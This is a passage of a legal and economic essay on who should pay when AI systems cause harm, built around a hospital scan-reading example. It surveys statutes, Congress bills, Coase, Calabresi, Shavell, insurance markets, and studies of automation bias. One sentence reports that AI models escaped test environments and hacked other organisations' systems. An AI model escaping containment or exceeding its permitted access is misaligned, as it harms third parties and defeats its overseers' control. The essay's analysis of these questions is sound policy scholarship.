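Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. Matthias's argument that nobody had enough control over a learning machine therefore cannot by itself defeat a claim for damages.

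Under AB 316, fault must still be proved, and the law does not name who pays. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. In California, the hospital could not defend itself by saying that the system missed the tumour on its own, but it could argue that it chose a good system, gave reviewers enough time, and had no reason to expect the error.

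The Future of Life Institute's model bill contains a similar bar, and would also void any contract between businesses that shifts a frontier developer's liability onto someone else. Developers, distributors and deployers could each owe the victim the full amount, and would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. If the scan-reading developer counted as a frontier developer, a contract could not make the hospital pay the developer's share of the 2 million dollars.

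### Proposals in Congress

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, as Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* People whose systems are damaged by an AI agent usually have no contract with its developer, so only public law can determine who owes them compensation.

American law does not clearly decide who pays for harm caused by AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build, and the administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The law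 also leaves unsettled whether the developer or the user should pay, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced an AI Agent Accountability Act that would amend the hacking statute. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill has separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability.

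Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

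The two proposals would treat a careful developer differently. Suppose an agent breaks into a clinic's records, which cost $500,000 to restore, even though its developer had installed every safeguard experts recommend. The developer would have to pay under Trahan's draft but probably not under the Hawley-Murphy bill, because it took reasonable precautions. If the developer had left out a standard safeguard, the clinic could expect to recover the cost under either proposal, and a prosecutor might also bring charges under the Hawley-Murphy bill.

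A realist can accept both approaches to payment but should look closely at the criminal penalties. A developer that "should have known" about a danger was careless, so convicting it does not punish the innocent. But criminal law usually requires more than carelessness for a serious offence. According to 葉, Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He told the Senate that intent requirements limit what criminal law can do about AI harms. Strict liability would avoid that problem by compensating victims without convicting anyone.

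An earlier bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, would apply product liability law to AI systems in general. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for suing under it: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill also has a title on unconscionable limits to liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent. The hospital might then escape the patient's claim about the system's design, but only if she could collect from the developer.

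### Weil and Ramakrishnan

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for legal changes that would make AI companies liable for what their systems do. He has warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet nobody would be liable.

Weil's case for strict liability starts with negligence law, which normally requires the victim to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. But nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably safe, so a developer can take every known precaution and still release something dangerous. The most important decision may be whether to release the system at all, and courts in negligence cases seldom ask whether a company should have given up an activity altogether. If the developer has to pay for the harm regardless of fault, it must weigh that decision itself,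 and it knows more about the system than any judge. In a longer article due in 2027, Weil combines strict liability with punitive damages, partly because no company could pay for the worst disasters after they happen.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for foundation models. Users and the public gain much more from a model than they pay for, so the developer gets only part of the benefit, but strict liability would make it pay for all the harm. Suppose a release would bring the developer 100 million dollars in profit and other people 300 million in benefits, but would cause 150 million in harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Society would gain 250 million dollars overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose 50 million, so it would not release the model. A court applying negligence law could count everyone's benefits and find the release reasonable.

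Without the outside benefits, the same figures support Weil. The release would then cost society 50 million dollars more than it brought in. A strictly liable developer would cancel it, but a developer liable only for negligence might go ahead unless it expected a court to find the release itself careless.

Ramakrishnan accepts that victims may struggle to prove carelessness, and proposes a "malfunction doctrine" borrowed from product liability. A victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect. For instance, an agent might empty a stranger's bank account. The doctrine would remove much of strict liability's practical advantage, while still letting a developer persuade the jury that it had been careful.

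He also thinks the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating or disclosing the risks of their own models, so he wants regulation before release as well as liability afterwards. Strict liability might discourage developers less, since a victim would not need to prove what the developer knew, but evidence of a known flaw could still help prove that the model caused the harm.

Neither argument works equally well for every victim. Benefits to users are a weak reason for leaving a stranger to pay for a hacked network, since she may have gained nothing from the agent. Desai argues in *'Strict liability'* that this is a matter of fairness, because strict liability would move risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for the scan-reading system, because the patients who run the risk also gain from better diagnosis. But it is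 only an argument against making the developer pay out of its own profits, not against compensating the patient.

The United States faced a similar problem with vaccines, which protect many people who never pay for them and occasionally injure someone even when nobody was careless. Since 1988, a federal fund has compensated people with certain injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A similar charge on AI-read scans could fund compensation for injured patients without implying that anyone did wrong.

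### Making the AI system pay

A legislature could also try to make the AI system itself the liable person. Legal persons do not have to be human. A company can own property and defend a lawsuit, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality, with guardians to act for it. That year, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament rejected legal personality for AI.

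To pay damages, an AI system would need assets of its own, someone authorized to defend claims and pay them, and protection against owners who might withdraw those assets. Roman law had a partial model. A master could let an enslaved person manage a fund called a *peculium*, and people who dealt with that person could claim against the master up to the fund's value.

A fund for the scan-reading system would have to collect 20 dollars per scan if one scan in 100,000 led to an award of 2 million dollars. But the first such error might come after only 10,000 scans, when the fund held 200,000 dollars, a tenth of the award. The fund would therefore need starting capital or insurance, which the developer or the hospital would have to provide.

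Making the system a legal person would therefore add little to a law that required those companies to insure it. It could also do harm if the change released the companies from liability, because the patient would have a claim against a nearly empty account, much like a claim against the reviewer and her 150,000 dollars.

In a 2024 article, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a more ambitious case for AI rights. They argue that future systems with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and bring claims, because a system with something to lose would have more reason to cooperate with people. If such systems exist, making them pay could become worthwhile. The scan-reading system has no goals of its own, so losing money would not matter to it.

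Making the AI system a legal person would help even less with explanation and blame. The system could produce an apology, but the patient would still need the developer's engineers to explain why it missed her tumour. Punishing the system would be open to Sparrow's objection that a machine cannot suffer.

### What the hospital's contract would need

A public rule that makes people pay when they are not at fault is easier to defend if it was made through a legitimate process, if those people can afford to pay and are connected to the activity, and if they had notice in advance. A private contract can meet some of these conditions.

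A statute has a claim to bind the patient even though she never agreed to it, because legislators answer to voters, have to publish the rules they make, and can repeal them. The process is not always fair. The nuclear industry had far more influence over its liability rules than the people who would live near the plants, though those people could at least vote. By signing the clause, the reviewer gives it some authority over herself, if she had a real choice, but none over the patient.

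The Paris Convention requires operators to carry insurance because making someone liable achieves little if they can't pay. Ordinary contract law does not require the hospital to insure the reviewer for the liability she accepted.

The party who pays can be linked to the activity in different ways. Rylands chose to have the reservoir, and the nuclear operator runs the plant. The insurer of a self-driving car doesn't control the car, but it accepted the risk for a premium that reflects the likely losses. A contract can create this kind of link, but the reviewer's would do so only if the wages included a realistic price for the risk. A contractor with 150,000 dollars is unlikely to have been paid enough to cover a loss of 2 million dollars.

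A company that builds a nuclear plant today knows beforehand what it will owe after an accident. Rylands did not, because the judges announced their rule only after his reservoir had burst. The reviewer had better notice than he did, since she could read the clause before signing. But unless she also knew the system's error rate and the pace of work, she could not judge the risk she was accepting.

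A legislature could still choose badly, for example by making whoever signs an AI-drafted report solely liable for it. The law would be public, and every reviewer would know about it in advance. But unlike the hospital's contract, it could take away the patient's claims against the hospital and the developer.

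## How the choice of payer changes care and compensation

A law that made reviewers solely liable would probably leave more tumours undetected and more patients uncompensated, because reviewers can neither improve the system nor afford to compensate patients for the harm. Economists judge liability rules mainly by effects like these: how many accidents a rule prevents, what the prevention costs, and who bears the remaining losses. Their best-known argument, however, is that the choice of payer sometimes makes no difference to how much care people take.

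### Coase and the straying cattle

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagines a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and eat the crops. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another 3 dollars' worth of crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he will keep the third steer only if it brings him more than 3 extra dollars. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars to give it up, which he loses by keeping it. The steer costs him 3 dollars either way, so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only how much money each neighbour has.

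Coase concludes that the result is "independent of the legal position" if bargaining costs nothing. Medema (2020) separates this into two claims. The first is that rational people who can bargain for free will reach an efficient result whoever starts with the legal rights. The second, that they will reach the same efficient result whoever starts with those rights, holds only under further conditions, including that their wealth does not limit what they can offer.

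The scan-reading system causes one 2-million-dollar harm a year on average. An improved version would cost an extra 600,000 dollars a year and prevent half of that harm, or 1 million dollars a year on average. If the hospital is liable for everything, it will buy the fix. If the reviewer were solely liable instead, and rich enough to pay every claim, she would want an extra 2 million dollars a year to sign the reports, or 1 million with the fix in place. The hospital would then buy the fix to save 1 million in fees. Kathleen Segerson and Tom Tietenberg reached a similar result in 1992 for pollution fines, which have the same effect whether they fall on a company or its employee, provided that the two can adjust wages and both can pay.

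This is the economic case for letting people assign liability as they like. If this argument is correct, a court striking out the reviewer's clause would change her pay but not the number of missed tumours.

Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If nobody were liable, the hospital's patients would have to buy the fix themselves. One reviewer handles 2,000 reports a week, or about 100,000 a year. The fix would cost each of those patients 6 dollars and save each an average of 10, but nobody could collect the money from 100,000 strangers, most of whom don't yet know that they will need a scan. When bargaining costs this much, Coase says, the initial assignment of rights does affect the outcome.

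### Calabresi and the cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that if bargaining will not move the cost of accidents to the right party, the law should put it on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Two years later, he and Jon Hirschoff added that a court only has to decide who is in the best position both to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. The court need not work out the best precaution itself.

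For most missed tumours, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply is the hospital or the developer. The hospital sets the pace of review and can count its errors, while the developer can change the software. If a court can't tell which of them could prevent the harm more cheaply, Calabresi suggests holding liable the one who can most easily pay the other to act. The hospital already has contracts with both the developer and the reviewer, so it could pay the developer to improve the software or the reviewer to spend more time reading.

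The reviewer is best placed to prevent one kind of error, the kind she makes by skimming. Looking at each scan for the full 72 seconds takes some effort from her and none from anyone else. Calabresi's approach therefore gives some support for holding her liable for her own haste, but none for holding her liable for the system's design.

### The judgment-proof reviewer

Unlike the imaginary rich reviewer, who could pay every claim, the real one has only 150,000 dollars. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains why this matters in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with 30,000 dollars who faces a liability of 100,000 will treat it like a liability of 30,000, because that is all they can lose. They will therefore take too little care, and may take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

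The value of the 600,000-dollar fix to each possible payer depends on how much that payer stands to lose. The second row assumes that the hospital recovers 270,000 dollars per harm from the developer and the reviewer under its contracts.

| Who is liable to the patient | Payer's loss per harm | Payer's yearly saving from the fix | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, recovering nothing | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
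| Hospital, recovering $270,000 | $1,730,000 | $865,000 | Yes |
| Developer alone, up to $120,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Reviewer alone, with $150,000 | $150,000 | $75,000 | No |

The last figure covers all the reviewers together, because once a claim has taken everything one reviewer has, her replacement is liable for the next harm. Bargaining doesn't help here. A well-informed reviewer would ask for about 150,000 dollars a year to take on the risk, and the fix would lower her price by only 75,000, so the hospital would rather pay her than buy the fix. The patients, who have no part in the bargain, lose the other 1.85 million dollars each time.

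According to a comment on AI in radiology quoted in AJMC (2026), a managed care publication, software companies usually have little exposure to liability, which leaves individual practitioners "holding the bag".

A hospital that owes nothing also has too much reason to use the system. Suppose that fast checking saves it 1.2 million dollars a year, and that slow human reading would avoid all 2 million dollars of harm. Even with the fix, the system costs 1.6 million dollars a year in harm and software, which is more than the hospital saves. A fully liable hospital would therefore go back to slow reading, but one that has shifted the liability to reviewers would keep using the system and save the 1.2 million.

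Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a company that can pay at most 1 million dollars per harm might save only 500,000 dollars a year from a fix that costs 600,000, so it has no financial reason to buy it. Under negligence, a court would probably find the company careless for not buying the fix, since it prevents 1 million dollars of harm. If the company buys it, it escapes liability and saves 1 million dollars. But the patients who are still harmed then get nothing, because nobody was careless. A legislature may therefore have to choose between better care and better compensation when the payer has modest means.

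Small assets matter less when the precaution requires little effort or money. If reading each scan properly takes effort that the reviewer values at 20,000 dollars a year, and it prevents a quarter of the harms, it saves her 37,500 dollars in expected liability. She has enough at stake to stop skimming, but far too little to justify replacing the software.

### What insurance changes

Insurance that pays the whole 2 million dollars compensates the patient, but it encourages care only if the premium reflects the fix. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be 2 million dollars a year without the fix and 1 million with it, so whoever pays the premium could spend 600,000 dollars on the fix to save 1 million. If the insurer charges the same amount either way, a fully insured hospital saves nothing by buying the fix and has less reason to buy it than it would without insurance.

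The saving also has to reach someone who can make the change. A reviewer could not pay a premium of $2 million a year from her wages, so the hospital would have to fund it through higher fees. If it did, the hospital would have a reason to buy the fix, which would lower the premium. If it left her to find her own policy, she would probably go without one. Shavell points out that people with few assets have little reason to insure, because most of the premium pays for losses they would not have borne without insurance. For the reviewer, that share would be 92.5 per cent.

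A legislature could make insurance compulsory, as it does for nuclear plants. In Shavell's model, people then take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful they are, but people with full cover take no care if insurers cannot. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that asset requirements may keep people with few assets out of work they could usefully do. Requiring each reviewer to have 2 million dollars of her own would exclude nearly everyone, including careful reviewers who could have paid a reasonable premium.

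### How insurers treated AI in 2026

Ordinary business insurance policies used to cover losses from AI because they didn't mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026 the company that drafts standard policies for most American general liability insurers introduced an optional exclusion for injuries arising out of generative AI. Its definition of generative AI covers trained systems that can create text, so it would probably include one that drafts scan reports. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that a related form removes cover for these injuries from the products section of a policy. If a small developer's insurer adopted that form, the developer could immediately become unable to pay court judgments for such injuries.

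Insurers have good reason to be wary. They have few past losses to base a price on, and a single faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once, whereas careless human readers make their mistakes separately.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from some of their policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Insurers with permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A month later, the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according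 to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

The hospital would normally rely on malpractice insurance, which is separate from general liability cover and whose insurers have so far been more willing to cover AI. One large malpractice insurer, The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no exclusion for AI and would still defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim. Beazley's *Digital health at an inflection point* (2026) describes a questionnaire about clients' use of AI and explicit cover that the insurer is developing for AI in diagnosis. Beazley is even willing to insure some AI treatment that no human oversees at the time. Improper supervision was the second most frequent and second most costly cause of loss in its health care claims over the past ten years, after medical negligence, so it has reason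 to ask a hospital how long its reviewers get for each scan.

Insurers are also starting to offer specialist AI policies. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses that use AI agents. Allen describes one from Munich Re that pays out if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. This suits the hospital's problem well, because the insurer has to measure the error rate that the fix would lower. But the specialist policies Allen describes pay at most 25 to 50 million dollars per customer, which would cover a few missed tumours but not a fault that affected every hospital using the same system.

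Whether insurance will make AI safer is uncertain. Allen cites a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in which insurers admitted they often cannot tell whether a client uses AI, let alone how carefully. He also discusses Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's finding that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and did little to improve their clients' security. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic that a market for AI insurance will develop, and think fears about insurability are exaggerated. They may be right that victims will get paid, but Schwarcz and Wolff's finding suggests that an insurance market can grow large without making its clients much more careful.

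### Control over the next accident

The economic argument gives even someone who cares only about results a reason to consider control, although it began by treating the choice of payer as unimportant. Liability prevents no harm if the person who bears it can neither reduce the risk nor pay someone else to reduce it. Shavell applies this to vicarious liability, which reduces risk to the extent that the additional payer has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

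This differs from the control that realists require for blame, which is the reviewer's ability to have caught the particular tumour that was missed. Economists ask who can reduce the number of tumours missed next year, whether by making an improvement or by buying one. The hospital may be able to halve that number even if it had no way to catch this particular tumour.

A hospital may also be blameless. Even after it has bought the fix, slowed the pace and checked its results, it will still cause one harm every two years on average. An economist may want it to pay for those harms too, so that it keeps looking for improvements and, as Weil argued about developers, weighs the remaining harm when deciding whether to use the system.

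### Whether the patient is owed money by a wrongdoer

Legal philosophers who defend corrective justice, the idea that a person who wrongs another must repair that wrong, think economists have misunderstood what a lawsuit is. Ernest Weinrib argues in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995) that economists' two aims, deterrence and compensation, cannot explain why one particular person must pay another. A fine paid to the government could deter the hospital without giving the patient any money, and a public fund could compensate the patient without taking any from the hospital. For Weinrib, the patient can sue the hospital because it wronged her, and the payment repairs that wrong.

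Arthur Ripstein reaches a similar conclusion in *Private Wrongs* (2016). He argues that people's rights over their bodies and property survive when somebody violates them. Damages give the victim a substitute, as far as money can, for what she was entitled to keep. On this view, the patient has no claim against a company merely because it is rich or could cheaply improve its software.

The objection is strongest when the cheapest cost avoider is the victim. Suppose each patient could halve the risk by paying 5 dollars for a second reading elsewhere. All 100,000 readings would cost 500,000 dollars, which is 100,000 less than the hospital's fix. If patients knew this and could easily arrange it, Calabresi's test would favour leaving the loss with them. Yet if the hospital's reader skimmed a patient's scan, most people would say the hospital had wronged her, even though she had not bought a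 second reading.

One of several replies from economists, made by Richard Posner and others, is that paying damages to victims is a practical way to enforce the law, because victims know they were hurt and the prospect of money gives them a reason to sue. This explains why the patient should receive something, but not why she should receive exactly what she lost. If only half of the injured patients sued, the same reasoning would favour charging the hospital 4 million dollars per claim, although a patient might sue for much less.

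Posner's better reply is that corrective justice requires people to repair wrongs but does not settle what counts as a wrong. Someone still has to decide whether spending 72 seconds on a scan is careless, which is hard without comparing the cost of more time with the harm it would prevent. Weinrib and Ripstein can accept that courts weigh some costs, but they deny that a person may impose a serious risk on someone else just because avoiding it would cost slightly more than the expected harm.

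Louis Kaplow and Shavell go further in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002). They argue that a rule chosen for its fairness, at the expense of people's well-being, can leave everyone worse off. The fix lowers the average loss for each of the hospital's patients from 20 dollars per scan to 10, and adds 6 dollars to what each pays even if the hospital passes on the whole price. A rule that gave the hospital no reason to buy the fix, on the ground that it had wronged nobody, would therefore leave every patient 4 dollars worse off per scan. A defender of corrective justice can answer that a regulator could require the fix without pretending that the hospital had wronged anyone. That answer works as long as the regulator knows the fix exists, but the hospital and the developer are likely to know first.

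The two sides disagree most about a careful hospital. Weinrib would generally not make it pay and would leave any help for the patient to the public, whereas an economist might make it pay for the sake of future patients. They disagree much less about the reviewer's clause. If she read the scan as well as anyone could in 72 seconds, she did the patient no wrong that she must repair, and taking 150,000 dollars from her would not pay for the fix.

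## Evidence on human overseers and on whom people blame

The hospital could still defend its clause by pointing out that it hired the reviewer to catch the system's mistakes. If people can reliably catch such mistakes, she has more control than we would expect from her 72 seconds.

### Laws that rely on a human check

Many laws rely on people to correct algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the policies require.

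People sometimes trust algorithms too much. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. People also sometimes make results worse by overriding algorithms. American judges often rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

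Green also objects that these policies let an agency satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal human, and then blame that person when the algorithm fails. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a human check works before they adopt an algorithm. Most of the research in the survey predates today's chatbots and medical AI, but newer experiments on clinicians have had broadly similar results.

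### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
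|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the reviewer performed like the most experienced group, she would still misread more than half of the scans that the system got wrong. But the table probably overstates the harm from bad advice, because the middle column shows how radiologists did with correct help rather than alone.

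Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had a better baseline. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI system's estimates. The AI brought the experts' answers closer to the truth on average. But it also led them to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, and to correct a mistake in only 29. A judgment counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25 per cent threshold that matters for genetic testing. A tool can improve the average estimate and still cause errors that its users would not have made alone.

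The experts assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. They accepted bad advice equally often with and without it, 19 times in 280 assessments, though with so few cases the experiment could easily have missed a difference. When they accepted bad advice under the countdown, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 without the countdown. They also moved further towards the AI's answer when time was short. Rosbach and colleagues add that pathologists usually feel time pressure from a pile of cases, not from a countdown. The reviewer has 400 reports to sign and 72 seconds for each, and so faces both kinds of pressure.

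Training does not seem to make doctors immune to bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on half of the cases. That group averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors may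 gain more from AI advice after such training. The training may help them use good advice without teaching them to spot bad advice.

The reviewer's task may be harder than these experiments suggest, because the researchers made errors common, while she may read thousands of correct reports between serious errors. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes how people get worse at noticing problems when they passively watch a system that usually works. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, its pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

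### Where people and AI did better together

How a hospital presents AI advice can make a large difference to diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, and others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12 percentage points higher than those without AI.

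Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that explanations help doctors find the AI's errors. Radiologists followed the AI about 30 per cent of the time when its diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning were both wrong, and just as often when it gave a wrong diagnosis with no explanation. They followed a wrong first choice on a ranked list 80 per cent of the time. So avoiding the list seems to matter more than adding the reasoning. The step-by-step version of GPT-4 was also right slightly more often, which may account for some of its advantage.

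The most encouraging evidence comes from Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial with nearly 106,000 women, an AI system marked suspicious areas and assigned each scan to one or two readers, depending on its risk. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that this approach detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent with the usual two readers. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

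The trial shows that a hospital can cut reading time and find more cancers if it directs its radiologists' attention to the scans that most need it. It does not show that any one radiologist could correct the AI, because the researchers compared two whole ways of working. The people who designed the arrangement had the most control over the result.

People who check AI agents face a similar difficulty. Participants in the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors when reading a record of an agent's steps. The researchers then built a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Extra confidence may even do harm, since the pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied more on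 the AI when they felt surer of the answers they gave with its help.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can place more blame on overseers who often cannot correct the system, although a realist would expect them to place less. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology instead of the operator.

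One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Press coverage concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice for such a situation. They had some control, because the aircraft could still fly and more than four minutes passed before it hit the sea. They made mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the people who designed the sensors, the cockpit and the training.

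In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but had never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one. The person in this car, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone.

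In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez, an Uber employee, for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber paid a settlement to Herzberg's family.

Htin's view that Vasquez became a "liability sponge" for a badly designed system is only half right. She could have watched the road, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so she had much more control than a reviewer whose scan shows a tumour too faint to see. But Uber could foresee that someone sitting alone in a car that mostly drove itself would stop paying attention. Prosecutors charged Vasquez because she was at fault, but that doesn't explain why they charged nobody who had designed the test.

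A Florida jury divided responsibility more evenly in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, which had designed Autopilot and decided where drivers could use it. The jury set compensation at 129 million dollars, of which Tesla owed about 43 million, and added 200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

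### The nurse, the board and the machine

Real cases like these cannot show how people's judgments would change if the operator had more or less control, but experiments can. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments in which a total of 780 participants read about a hospital AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. In some versions a nurse had to approve each of the system's decisions, in others the nurse only monitored the system and could step in, and in the rest the nurse had no part once the system was running.

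Participants blamed the nurse about equally whether the nurse's role was to approve or to monitor, and much less when the nurse had no part. The second experiment also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants blamed the hospital's board and IT staff more but did not blame the nurse any less.

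This is the best evidence for Elish's idea, and it implies that a jury that learns about the 72 seconds may blame the hospital more without excusing the reviewer. The result is also hard to reconcile with simple realism as a description of how people assign blame. People consider control when they judge the managers, but they seem to treat the nurse's closeness to the harm as a reason for blame in itself.

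Whether people blame the human or the machine more seems to depend on how researchers describe the accident. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. In a later study by Franklin and colleagues, participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

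### When jurors cannot blame the AI

An AI system is not a legal person, so jurors who blame it must eventually reassign its share of the fault to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested whom jurors choose. They recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories about generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and lost business data.

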